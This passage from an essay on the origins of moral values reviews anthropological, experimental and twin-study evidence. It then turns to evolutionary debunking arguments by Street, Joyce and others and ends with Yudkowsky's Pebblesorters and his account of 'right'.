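The agreement is also very general. Nearly every society in the sample recognized property, but they varied in who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. Some seemed to put family above the group, and others did the reverse. Much moral disagreement is about such rankings, but the coders could not measure them because they recorded only whether a value was present. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, gave the example of Confucius, who held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi also valued both family and justice, but he held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father.

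It also matters whose values an anthropologist wrote down. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that the norms a society enforces depend largely on the balance of power among its factions. If he is right, some of the recorded praise for deference may come from the people to whom others defer.

### Offers to a stranger in fifteen societies

Experiments can measure how strongly people act on a value they all profess. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous partner. Both get their shares if the partner accepts and nothing if the partner refuses. A partner who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who cared only about money and expected this would offer as little as possible.

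*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported games from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Mean offers ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rarely refused low offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

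Offers were higher where people traded more in markets, and where they gained more from working with people outside their immediate family. Individual differences in age, sex or wealth explained little. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people bring the habits of daily life into an unfamiliar game. For example, whale hunters already have rules for dividing a large catch among a crew, while a Machiguenga family produces most of what it needs by itself.

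The study covered only fifteen societies, and the anthropologists relied largely on their own judgement to rank them on market involvement. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already deal fairly with strangers will find it easier to trade. In 2010, Henrich and colleagues published a second round of studies that used a better measure of market involvement, the share of a household's food that it buys. The link with markets held, and people who belonged to a world religion also tended to make higher offers.

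A generous offer in the ultimatum game may express a terminal goal or an instrumental one, because a selfish proposer who fears refusal will also offer a lot. The second round therefore included the dictator game, in which the partner cannot refuse. People from more market-oriented societies gave more in that game too, so fear of refusal cannot fully explain the pattern. Giving varied between societies, but even the Machiguenga gave away an average of about a quarter of the money in the ultimatum game, and people in every society behaved as if they cared about more than money.

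### Kinship, the Church and national values

*The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) tries to trace a set of values to a historical cause. From late antiquity the Western Church restricted marriage between relatives, and at its widest the ban reached sixth cousins. Schulz and colleagues argue that this gradually broke up clans and left people in small households that had to deal with strangers. Populations that had spent more centuries under the Western Church were, on average, more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. The paper also found related patterns between regions within European countries and among the children of immigrants.

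If they are right, a rule about marriage changed how much people value loyalty and independence, an effect the Church probably did not intend. The weak point is that the expansion of the Western Church is essentially one historical episode, and the places it reached early also shared trade routes, legal traditions and much else. Comparing regions within a country controls for influences common to the whole country, but not for regional differences that existed before the Church arrived.

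The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, obedience, homosexuality and similar subjects since 1981. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) used data from 65 societies and found that societies tended to shift towards tolerance and self-expression as they grew richer. Historically Protestant, Orthodox, Islamic and Confucian societies remained distinct at similar levels of wealth, although many social scientists had once expected modern life to make national values more alike.

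In *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed survey answers from 76 countries up to 2022. They found that national values had generally moved further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. But neighbouring countries had become more alike.

This need not contradict Cofnas, who accepts that societies have been converging on liberalism and explains the trend by self-interest and growing prosperity. Societies can move in the same direction while the gap between them widens. If acceptance of divorce rises from 40 to 80 per cent in one country and from 20 to 30 per cent in another, both have become more liberal, but the difference between them has grown from 20 points to 50. The survey also covers only four decades, so it cannot show whether the slower countries will eventually catch up.

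### What twins can and cannot show

People in the same country also differ in their values, and twin studies try to estimate how much of that variation comes from genes and how much from environment. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If growing up together makes both kinds of twins equally alike, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes.

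Call the correlation between identical twins' answers to a questionnaire r(I) and the correlation between fraternal twins' answers r(F). The simplest estimates are then

heritability = 2 × [r(I) − r(F)]

shared environment = 2 × r(F) − r(I)

everything else = 1 − r(I).

The difference is doubled because fraternal twins share half of the relevant genes, so the comparison reflects only the other half. If r(I) is 0.5 and r(F) is 0.3, heritability is 0.4. Another 0.1 comes from surroundings that make twins alike, such as their parents' views. The remaining 0.5 comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error.

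Alford, Funk and Hibbing applied this method to American twins in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005). Genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation on an overall index of political attitudes, and shared upbringing for about a tenth. For identification with a political party, shared upbringing accounted for about two fifths of the variation and genes for only about a seventh. Children seem to inherit political leanings through their parents' genes but get their party identification from the household they grow up in.

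*Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time* (Hatemi et al., 2009) found little sign of genetic influence before about the age of twenty, when most twins still lived at home. This influence appeared in early adulthood, perhaps because people who have left home are freer to choose friends and surroundings that suit them. Twito and Knafo-Noam's 2020 review of twin studies covered personal values, such as benevolence and the desire for power, and also found that genes and experiences the twins didn't share mattered much more than the family environment.

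A heritability of 0.4 for benevolence means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in benevolence within one population at one time, not that genes produced 40 per cent of anyone's benevolence. The figure would change if people's surroundings became more or less alike. Heritability also does not measure how much natural selection contributed to a value. If selection alone had made every parent care equally about their children, parental care would not vary, so its heritability would be undefined.

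Culture can also have a strong effect on values even when the figure for shared environment is small. Two families in Ohio may raise their children differently, but both live in twenty-first-century America. The twin method only measures differences between people, so it misses any effect this common culture has on every child's values.

The assumption of equal surroundings may also fail. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the method will overestimate the influence of genes. People also tend to marry partners who share their politics, which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the formula assumes and leads to an underestimate.

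### Migrants' children

A family that moves to another country takes its culture along but leaves behind the old country's laws, wages and neighbours. If the children's values still follow those of the old country, their present surroundings alone cannot explain those values.

Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility*, studied American-born women whose parents had immigrated, so all of them lived under American institutions. Those whose families came from countries where women had many children in 1950 tended to have more children themselves, and those whose families came from countries where more women had jobs tended to work more. Luttmer and Singhal (2011), in *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, found a similar pattern in Europe. Immigrants from countries where people favoured income redistribution tended to favour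 it too, and so did their children, though the association was weaker. One would expect this weakening if new surroundings gradually change what families pass down.

Behaviour can change much faster than that when the incentives change. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, counted the unpaid parking fines of United Nations diplomats in New York, who had immunity and could not be forced to pay. Diplomats from more corrupt countries left more fines unpaid. In 2002 the city gained the power to remove offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98 per cent. The diplomats probably had not come to respect parking rules more. Their earlier conduct is better evidence of their values, because nothing then forced them to pay.

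Migrants are not a random sample of the people they leave behind. Many also settle near others from the same country, so their children's surroundings are partly those of the old country. The design separates what a family transmits from what the new country supplies, but migrants pass on genes as well as customs, and the design does not by itself separate the two.

### Sibling incest: an instinct and a taboo

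The aversion to sex between siblings is a good case for tracing both influences together. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people develop a sexual aversion to those they live with in early childhood. Inbreeding harms offspring, and children who grow up together are nearly always siblings, so selection could easily favour an aversion that relies on a shared childhood as a proxy for kinship. Westermarck thought this aversion also explained the widespread taboo on incest.

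Some of the best evidence for the aversion comes from Taiwan, where some families adopted an infant girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. According to Cofnas, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these "minor marriages" produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than other marriages. This sign of dissatisfaction disappeared when the husband was at least nine years older than the bride, as one would expect if the aversion depends on being small children together.

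The other famous evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children ate, slept and showered together in groups of about 15. Early researchers reported that these children felt no attraction to one another as adults, although nobody had forbidden it. Shor and Simchai later interviewed people who had grown up this way. A third remembered strong attraction to at least one member of their group, another fifth remembered moderate attraction, and almost none reported aversion. Many also said their group had a norm against romances between members. The Taiwanese evidence therefore seems stronger, although fertility and divorce measure desire only indirectly.

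Cofnas argues that even if the aversion is real, it does not explain the taboo. He gives two reasons. The first, which he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that the instinct is directed at childhood companions, while the taboo forbids sex between siblings, including those who grew up apart. The second, which he takes from Wolf, is that the instinct concerns only one's own conduct, so it gives a person no obvious reason to care whether other siblings have sex.

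The philosopher Neven Sesardic offered an explanation for why the aversion is to people we grew up with, while the taboo is about siblings. He argues that people who feel the aversion try to make sense of it, and "brother" or "sister" comes to mind more readily than "person with whom I spent my early years". Cofnas replies that these categories may be so familiar only because societies already had rules about brothers and sisters. Even if Sesardic is right, his explanation does not show why people condemn incest between others.

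Disgust might fill that gap, if people who find an act disgusting come to think it wrong. Lieberman and Lobel (2012) tested this with adults from kibbutzim. They expected people who had spent longer with their childhood group to condemn sex between two members of such a group more strongly. In their first study, time together made no significant difference to these judgements. In the second, participants ranked ten acts from most wrong (1) to least wrong (10), and those who had spent longer together ranked such relationships as somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.34). But the average rank was 8.86, close to that of converting to another religion, while sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.76. The participants had shared far more of their early childhood with the group than with their siblings, so the aversion alone should have produced roughly the opposite order.

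Cofnas finds another explanation of incest taboos more promising, which is that people noticed the harm inbreeding does to children. In a survey of 60 cultures, the anthropologist William Durham found 40 in which people expected incest to have bad consequences, such as punishment or disease. In 20 of these, people said that it produced unhealthy offspring. Small communities whose members married one another also tended to have narrower taboos, and inbreeding is less dangerous there because many harmful genes have already been weeded out. People may have adjusted their rules to the danger they saw, or groups with suitable rules may have done better than others.

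On the recognition account, the taboo began as an instrumental rule. Pope Gregory I wrote in the late sixth century that experience had shown the children of cousins did not thrive. By the middle of the twentieth century most Western scientists believed that inbreeding was harmless, yet the taboo on sibling incest survived. Many people now say that sibling incest would be wrong whatever its consequences. If the account is correct, they want to avoid incest for its own sake, while their ancestors wanted to avoid it so that their children would be healthy.

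The instinct may still have helped, since a rule against something few people want to do is easy to keep. Cofnas himself thinks that norms which frustrate evolved impulses are less stable. But culture can also go against the instinct. Ordinary people in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred sibling marriage for at least two and a half centuries, and Zoroastrian religious authorities encouraged it for about fifteen hundred years. So selection may explain why most people do not desire their siblings and why a taboo is easy to maintain, while local history explains whether a society has a taboo and whom it covers.

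### Adaptive stories fitted after the fact

Most people want to help their relatives, and most societies teach a duty to do so, which kin selection could explain. Cofnas points out that many societies, including all nomadic foragers, also have rules that restrict favouritism towards relatives. Those rules make evolutionary sense too, because if everybody wants to favour their own family, everybody has a reason to stop others from doing it. An instinct to favour relatives would explain the duty and the restrictions equally well, so the existence of either gives little support to that explanation.

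Curry and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when Bloom objected that cooperation could not explain sexual morality. They suggested that people admire monogamy because it shares out partners evenly, and despise masturbation in men because they take it as a sign that a man cannot attract a mate. Smith and Kurzban, two other commentators, cited the Indian ban on killing cows, and Curry and colleagues replied that Hindus may regard the cow as family. Any of these explanations could be true, but Curry and colleagues already knew the norms when they proposed them, so their fit is weak evidence.

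Cofnas calls such accounts "how-possibly" explanations, because they describe a way a belief could have arisen without showing that it did arise that way. He thinks no current evolutionary explanation of moral beliefs does more than this. That seems a little harsh on accounts that make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Lieberman and Lobel used Westermarck's theory to predict who would condemn whom, and the prediction mostly failed. Curry and colleagues predict that societies will give most weight to whichever kinds of cooperation benefit them most, though their data did not allow them to test this.

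### Societies that share a history

Statistical tests usually treat each society as a separate case, but societies inherit customs from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Suppose 30 societies have markets and praise fairness to strangers, while 30 others do neither. If the first 30 all descend from one society that happened to do both, and the other 30 from one that did neither, the 60 societies provide only two independent pieces of evidence for a link between markets and fairness.

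Curry and colleagues used a sample spread across the world to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that it does not solve it. Their sources also date from 1704 to 2009, by which time missionaries, traders and colonial officials had carried the same ideas about property and obedience to many of these places. *Gods are watching and so what?*, an article on belief in moralizing gods, lists further weaknesses of such databases, including non-random gaps in the data and outdated coding schemes.

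Shared history matters a great deal in explaining why no society seems to condemn helping kin. People everywhere might approve of it because selection kept producing that approval in separate societies, or because all of them inherited it from the same early humans. Shared history matters less to whether any society condemns helping kin, since a single clear case would settle that. Comparing more societies cannot show whether Darwin's intelligent bees would approve of helping kin, because all the societies belong to one species.

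## Whether a selected origin justifies a value or undermines it

Frances Power Cobbe feared that Darwin's account of conscience would destroy people's belief in virtue. Others have treated a value's origin in selection as a reason in its favour. Both responses depend on inferring whether a value is justified from what caused it, and that inference needs a further premise.

### What else selection favoured

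When male lions take over a pride, they often kill cubs that other males fathered, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) imagines that humans had evolved in a similar way. Men would often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and women would not hold it against them. The essay *Moral imagination* gives the example of ichneumon wasps, whose larvae eat a living caterpillar from the inside and leave its heart and nervous system until last, which keeps their food fresh. Selection favoured this behaviour just as it favoured a mother's care for her young.

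People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and Street thinks selection favoured this tendency because it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. An act that increases a person's fitness can also be plainly wrong. Several fertility doctors have fathered dozens of children by secretly using their own sperm on patients, and hardly anyone thinks better of them for it.

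If selection justifies only those values that help people live together, then that benefit is what justifies them, and they would be just as good if someone had invented them recently.

A selected origin does not automatically count against a belief. Selection probably gave us our fear of heights, and falling off a cliff is dangerous. The danger helps to explain the fear, because animals that ignored it were more likely to die. It is much less clear whether moral truth could have helped to produce our moral beliefs in a similar way.

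### Street's dilemma

An evolutionary debunking argument starts from the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs and concludes that we have no grounds for thinking them true. Street aims hers at realism about value, the view that some truths about value and reasons, moral or otherwise, hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. Such a realist thinks that Hitler was depraved and would have been depraved even if everybody had come to admire him after full reflection.

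She starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Most people think that they have a reason to do what keeps them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. The opposite judgements are easy to conceive. But a creature that took kinship as a reason to do harm would attack its own young and leave few descendants, so we would not expect such judgements to be central to human morality.

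Street thinks selection acted on simple tendencies that we share with other animals, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that another chimpanzee's help calls for help in return. These tendencies then influenced the moral judgements that humans make with language and reflection, but she does not claim that people inherit the judgements themselves genetically. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative. Cofnas's complaint that such explanations show only how a belief could have arisen applies to her premise too, although she needs only its broad outline to be right.

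The realist must now say whether selection had any relation to the independent moral truths. If it had none, Street compares our situation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Similarly, selection pushed our ancestors towards values that helped them reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched the moral truths.

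A toy calculation shows how large the coincidence might be. Suppose there are twenty independent yes-or-no questions about value, and a process unrelated to the truth has an even chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all twenty right is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰), and its chance of getting at least fifteen right is about 2 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real moral questions are not independent and nobody knows that the chance for each is one half. But a realist who denies any relation between selection and moral truth seems to have little reason to think that our values are mostly correct.

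The realist can instead say that selection favoured our values because they were true. Street calls this the tracking account. She quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Because the tracking account is a scientific hypothesis, she compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account. On that account, a value connects a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who felt that they should care for their children left more descendants because they provided that care, whether or not the feeling was true.

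Street thinks that selection favored our values because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and that this explanation is much better than saying selection tracked moral truth. It doesn't require independent moral truths, and its mechanism is clear. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but a moral truth can't physically harm someone who fails to notice it. The explanation also accounts for our prejudices. Someone who holds that selection tracked the truth must either say that outsiders really do deserve worse treatment or admit that something else produced the belief that they do. In that case, something else could presumably have produced the belief that we should care for our children as well.

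Street rejects realism but still holds that things can matter. In her view, creatures came to value things because those that did tended to survive, and things have value only because creatures value them. Breaking a bone is bad because we judge it bad and would still judge it bad after weighing that judgement against our others. A man who thinks outsiders count for less is mistaken if he would give up that belief after weighing it against the facts and his other values. Street accepts the consequence that a perfectly consistent person with monstrous values would be making no mistake.

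Her argument applies to any cause, genetic or not, that has influenced our values enough and whose influence we can explain without mentioning moral truth. A realist who shows that Morley's "social selection" produced most of our values therefore still faces a version of the problem.

### Joyce's pill

The philosopher Richard Joyce reached a different conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines someone who believes that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo and then discovers that the belief came from a pill. The belief is true, but the pill would have produced it even if it were false, so the person should stop being confident about it until they find evidence.

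Joyce thinks selection gave us the whole idea of moral obligation in a similar way. People who felt bound to keep their promises were more reliable partners than people who recalculated their interests each time, and this explanation works whether or not anyone is really bound by anything. He concludes that our moral beliefs lack justification unless we can find independent support for them, not that they are false. He would also reject Street's solution, because he thinks moral claims are meant to bind people whatever they want.

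Someone who has taken a pill that gave them a belief about Waterloo can check that belief in a library. It is harder to see how they could check whether cruelty is wrong. Katia Vavova (2014) used this difference to object to debunking arguments. She argued that if we set aside all our moral beliefs, we have no idea what is morally true, so we can't tell whether selection has misled us. We are in a much better position if we may keep some of those beliefs and use them to check the others.

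Vavova is right that the debunker has not shown our moral beliefs to be mistaken, but Joyce needs only the weaker claim that we have no reason to trust them. His opponent may reply that this standard is too high, because we also can't show that our eyesight is reliable without relying on it at some point. But by relying on our eyes, we can discover how they work and why an animal with accurate vision would do better. The realist needs to give a comparable account of moral beliefs, even if it has to rely on some of them.

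### A third thing that explains both

Several realists propose that a third factor makes evolved values and moral truths agree, without claiming that selection tracked those truths. For David Enoch, this factor is survival. If survival is at least somewhat good, then selection has pushed creatures towards valuing something good by pushing them towards valuing what helps them survive. Enoch accepts that this still involves some luck, since selection might have promoted something worthless, but one coincidence is easier to believe in than thousands.

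Erik Wielenberg (2010) gave an account of the same type for rights. A creature needs a sophisticated mind to believe that it has rights, and he holds that having such a mind gives it rights. If so, anyone who believes "I have rights" is correct, whatever produced the belief.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune argues from pleasure and pain that selection could have given us true value judgements. Selection made nutritious food, sex and the welfare of our children pleasant to us, and we then came to judge them good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, most of these judgements are true. On this account, selection made these things good for us by making them pleasant, and also led us to believe they were good, without detecting that they were good beforehand.

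Skarsaune divides the question into two cases, so his argument doesn't assume that pleasure is good. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, selection has pushed us towards the truth. If not, many of our beliefs about value are false, but realists would have had to admit that even without considering selection, since anyone who is wrong about something so basic is wrong about a great deal.

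Street had argued that realists could not appeal to pain in this way. She imagines a drug that makes a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg. It is implausible that the sensation itself still gives the patient a reason to stop it, so the badness of pain seems to depend on our attitude to it. Skarsaune answers that prominent realists, including Parfit and Thomas Nagel, never meant to deny this. They hold that moral truths do not depend on what we *believe* about value, and disliking a sensation is not a belief. His reply seems fair, but the realism it defends gives our feelings a larger role than Street's definition allows.

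These accounts show that Street was too quick to say that tracking is the only relation a realist could propose, but they may not give us grounds for confidence in our values. A sailor who has drifted for a month can say that if the island ahead is Bermuda, he has reached Bermuda, but he still doesn't know where he is. Similarly, Skarsaune's argument shows that we are mostly right if pleasure is good, but selection would have led us to believe that pleasure is good whether or not it is.

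Lions that could talk could use the same reasoning. If killing a rival's cubs is good, then whatever made male lions approve of it has pushed them towards the truth. Skarsaune could object that pleasure is a far more plausible starting point than killing cubs, and to us it is, but he claims only that a pleasure is good for whoever feels it. If a lion enjoyed killing cubs, the enjoyment would usually be good for the lion. Showing that he should not kill them requires a premise about the cubs, and the pleasures and pains that selection gave him do not provide one.

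Skarsaune also argues for confidence on the grounds that we can resist the evolved tendencies that have nothing to do with pleasure and pain. Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject prejudice against outsiders. These examples suggest that selection leaves considerable room for reflection.

### Whether reasoning can correct its origins

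We worked out quantum mechanics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, and perhaps the same abilities can discover moral truths. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) argued that they already have. Evolution explains well why we favour ourselves and our relatives, but it doesn't explain well why we accept the principle that everyone's good matters equally, including a distant stranger's. They conclude that we grasp this principle by reason, and that it therefore survives the debunking arguments that defeat our more partial beliefs.

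Street responds to the idea that people could correct selection's influence on their values through reflection. She argues that people reflecting on their values always assess some of them by others. If selection distorted all of their values, the ones they use to assess the rest are distorted too.

Someone might believe that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, that foreigners differ from compatriots in no way that matters, and that a foreigner's pain counts for less. These three beliefs cannot all be true. The person can work this out by logic alone, without relying on any value that selection gave us, but logic does not determine which belief to drop. Most readers would drop the belief that a foreigner's pain counts for less, whereas someone with stronger tribal feelings would decide that nationality matters after all.

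When physicists faced a similar choice between their intuitions and their theories, experiments settled it, but ethics has no such experiments. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can say that the impartial principle is self-evident on careful reflection, but people have said the same of many principles. Selection may also have contributed to the impartial principle. Sympathy, a taste for simple rules and the habit of demanding consistency from opponents might together produce it, and none of these requires perceiving moral truth.

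Reflection can still move people far from the values that selection gave them. People have used it to discard beliefs that rested on factual errors, such as theories about the mental capacities of slaves. But reasoning apparently can't show that such a change is an improvement without assuming some values.

### Tracking facts about cooperation

The tracking account looks more promising if moral facts are ordinary facts about the world. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser (2017) suggest that moral thinking evolved partly to keep track of which rules and practices support cooperation. There are real facts about which ones do, and groups that got them wrong would have suffered. A population that learned to condemn cheating would have learned something true, roughly as it learned which plants were poisonous.

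Models of cultural evolution make it only partly plausible that the selection of genes and customs together tracks facts about cooperation. Punishment can sustain a useless rule as easily as a useful one, and Cofnas thinks the powerful largely decide which rules people enforce. Selection could therefore track these facts fairly well in some areas and badly in others.

Even if selection tracked facts about cooperation perfectly, the realist would still have to answer Street's question of why the moral facts should be facts about cooperation and not about something else. If the answer is that we care about cooperation, then what is morally true depends on our attitudes, and the view isn't realist in her sense. If the moral facts would be facts about cooperation whatever we cared about, the realist needs to explain how we came to know that they are. Selection explains why we would believe this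 whether or not it is true, so the original problem applies to this belief too.

Over the past few centuries, many societies have abandoned slavery, torture and the legal subordination of women. These changes went in much the same direction in different places, often against the inclinations that selection might have given people. Michael Huemer (2016) thinks the best explanation is that people gradually recognized moral truths.

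Cofnas explains the same trend without appealing to moral truth. He attributes it to self-interest and to growing prosperity, which makes it easier to feel for others. If he is right, even a worldwide convergence on liberalism would not show that gene-culture coevolution tracks moral truth. But liberalism could still be correct, and sympathy could have led people to it even if sympathy spread for ordinary reasons, so neither man can settle the issue by pointing to the convergence alone.

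### Lions and arithmetic

Critics of debunking often object that it proves too much, since selection also shaped our sense of number and nobody gives up arithmetic because of that. Joyce answers that arithmetic is different, because we can't explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that one and one make two without assuming that this is true. Suppose a woman sees one lion and then a second go behind a bush. If she sees one lion leave and decides that the bush is safe, the other may eat her.

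Justin Clarke-Doane (2012) pointed out that this explanation needs a fact about lions, not one about numbers. The fact is that a lion went behind the bush, a different lion did too, and only one of them came out. One can state this without mentioning the number two. A realist about mathematics thinks that numbers exist independently of lions and of anyone who counts them, and such numbers had no effect on who was eaten. So if Street's dilemma defeats realism about morality, a very similar argument seems to threaten realism about numbers.

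This comparison makes the dilemma less decisive, because many people would sooner doubt a philosophical argument than the independent truth of arithmetic. A debunker can still give up realism about both arithmetic and values, and Street herself suspects that her dilemma extends to our reasons for belief. But the two differ in practice, since a tribe that miscounted lions would soon be in trouble whatever its members wanted, while a tribe with sexual ethics very unlike ours might do well.

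### The people who sort pebbles

In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), Yudkowsky used a coincidence argument much like Street's. In the dialogue, one speaker marvels that natural selection, which lets elephants starve once their teeth wear out, produced creatures capable of love. The other gives the usual evolutionary explanations of parental love and friendship. Yudkowsky's argument is that if a standard independent of this history also made love good, its agreement with our values would be too much of a coincidence.

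The speakers conclude that love is a "moral miracle" but not a physical one. Selection tends to increase fitness, but it left us with values other than fitness. Looking back, we find it wonderful that we have these values, though anyone with different ones would have been amazed by something else.

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes the Pebblesorters, a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They eat, mate and trade only so that they can sort more pebbles. Nobody remembers why they started, and they can't explain what makes a heap correct. Their intuitions are reliable for small heaps, such as 23 or 29, and shaky for large ones. A leader named Biko declared that 91 was correct, and his people took centuries to see that he was wrong. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957.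 The war ended after a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

A correct heap has a prime number of pebbles, which a reader can work out but the Pebblesorters have not. Biko's heap of 91 (7 × 13) and the heap of 1,957 (19 × 103) are both incorrect. Biko's heap failed the standard behind the Pebblesorters' own intuitions even when everyone admired it. The Heap Relativists, a group of Pebblesorter philosophers, are therefore mistaken to infer from all the disagreement that opinions about heaps are mere fashion.

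An entire society can be wrong by its own standard, even if that standard began by accident and nobody can state it. This is enough to make sense of moral error and moral progress, but it doesn't give humans a reason to start sorting pebbles into prime-numbered heaps. Although it is an objective fact that 13 is prime, most of us wouldn't make even a small effort to correct a heap of 12.

### "Right" as the name of a standard

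*The Meaning of Right* (2008) applies the parable to humans. Yudkowsky thinks that "right" names the standard that human moral judgement follows, just as "correct" names primeness for the Pebblesorters. The human standard is far more complicated. It depends on whether people survive, are happy and control their own lives, whether anyone treats them unjustly, and much else that nobody could write down in full. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them.

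One can write the difference between this view and ordinary relativism as a difference between two functions. A simple relativist treats rightness as a function of two things,

Right(mind, act),

so that the answer depends on whose mind one puts in. Yudkowsky treats it as a function of the act alone,

Right(act),

with the human standard already built in. Take Obert's pill that makes him prefer murder. On the relativist's version, the answer for murder changes from "wrong" to "right" when he swallows it, because his mind has changed. On Yudkowsky's version nothing happens to the answer, since the pill changes Obert without changing the function. Obert would now want to do something wrong.

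The standard does not have to exist as a separate part of the physical world. When 17 pebbles are divided into groups of five, the remainder is definitely 2, even though it is not a physical property of any pebble. Yudkowsky thinks moral judgements can be true in a similar way, once it is clear which calculation they refer to.

Yudkowsky uses this to answer why happiness is good. If "good" stands for a long list that includes happiness, the question becomes why happiness matches a list with happiness on it, and there is hardly anything left to explain. This may strike many readers as a trick, because they wanted to know why *that* list deserves to be called "good". Yudkowsky replies that any answer they would accept has to come from something they already care about.

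### Judging values by one's own values

A person who asks whether to keep their values must use some values to answer. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular and argues that no mind can avoid it. He had made a similar point about beliefs in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). We expect the sun to rise because it always has, but if asked why the future should resemble the past, we can hardly answer without relying on past experience. *My Kind of Reflection* summarizes his view that it is acceptable to use induction to estimate how well induction will work.

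Circular reasoning of this kind would be vicious if it approved any value one started with. Yudkowsky's does not, because he rejects any general rule that one should obey one's intuitions or do what evolution programmed. His example is someone who objects to interracial marriage because it disgusts them and who calls the disgust a moral intuition. The person has reported a feeling, and they still have to check it against everything else they believe, including that a marriage between two willing adults harms nobody. Yudkowsky sees nothing wrong with using some of the feelings that selection gave us to reject others. A mind that discarded all its values before reflecting would have nothing left with which to judge them.

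He is probably right that some circularity is unavoidable, but his comparison with induction supports him less than it seems to. A creature that expected the future to be unlike the past would keep making predictions that failed, whereas the Pebblesorters can judge their love of prime heaps by their own standards, find it admirable, and never meet any difficulty that suggests otherwise. Their approval shows only that their values are consistent. That may be all the justification anybody can have, but it is weaker than people usually hope for when they ask whether their values are right.

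### Relativism under another name?

Every argument Yudkowsky makes for the human standard works equally well for the Pebblesorters' standard. Their philosophers could say that "correct" names primeness, that a pill could not make 91 correct, and that they sort pebbles because it is correct and not merely because they want to. Critics have reasonably asked how his theory differs from saying that each species has its own morality.

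Street had already classified views of this kind as antirealist. She imagines two communities that each use their actual attitudes to fix what "good" refers to. When one says that the good is N and the other says that it is M, they aren't contradicting each other, because they mean different things by "good". No standard outside both communities determines whose meaning is better. For Street, this makes the view antirealist even if each community firmly insists that its own values would have remained good if its attitudes had been different.

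Yudkowsky denies that he is a relativist. To keep the meanings apart, he puts a "p" in front of the Pebblesorters' moral words, so that a heap of 13 is p-right and saving a child is right. He thinks humans and Pebblesorters could agree on every fact about what is right and what is p-right, including that sorting pebbles is not right and saving children is not p-right. They would still act differently, because only humans are moved by what is right. He also says without irony that humans are better than Pebblesorters, since "better" is a human word and caring about conscious lives is part of what it means.

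On this account, two species could fight a war over a planet without disagreeing about anything, just as two thirsty travellers can fight over one bottle of water. This sounds odd because each species would naturally describe the other as wrong about how to use the planet. Yudkowsky's description may still be accurate for creatures as different from us as the Pebblesorters.

*Seq Rerun: The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?*, a later discussion thread about one of Yudkowsky's essays, quotes a reader who tried to find a less symmetrical answer. The reader holds that human morality approximates objective truths about well-being and cooperation, much as human counting approximates truths about numbers. On this view, a creature that cares most about prime heaps is not doing morality, just as someone who watches sheep and recites "one, two, seventeen, six" is not counting. This may be right, but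 the Pebblesorters can accept all of it. They may even cooperate very well, since large heaps take many workers. Facts about cooperation would help them build heaps without giving them a reason to care about anybody's well-being for its own sake.

The theory has more trouble with disagreements among humans. People who argue about what is "right" have a common subject if the word names a standard that all of us share, but if our standards differ, they may be talking about different things, as humans and Pebblesorters do. Yudkowsky expects most human standards to overlap, and thinks people might agree much more closely if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. The surveys of what societies praise give him some support, at least for general values such as helping kin, but they provide much less evidence about how people would rank those values. He allows that people's standards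 might not converge, in which case his account would imply that some human moral disputes have no single answer.

### What remains arbitrary on each view

These philosophers disagree about whether a parent's care for a child could as easily have been different and whether it is justified. None of them thinks that it lacks a cause or that the parent could drop it at will.

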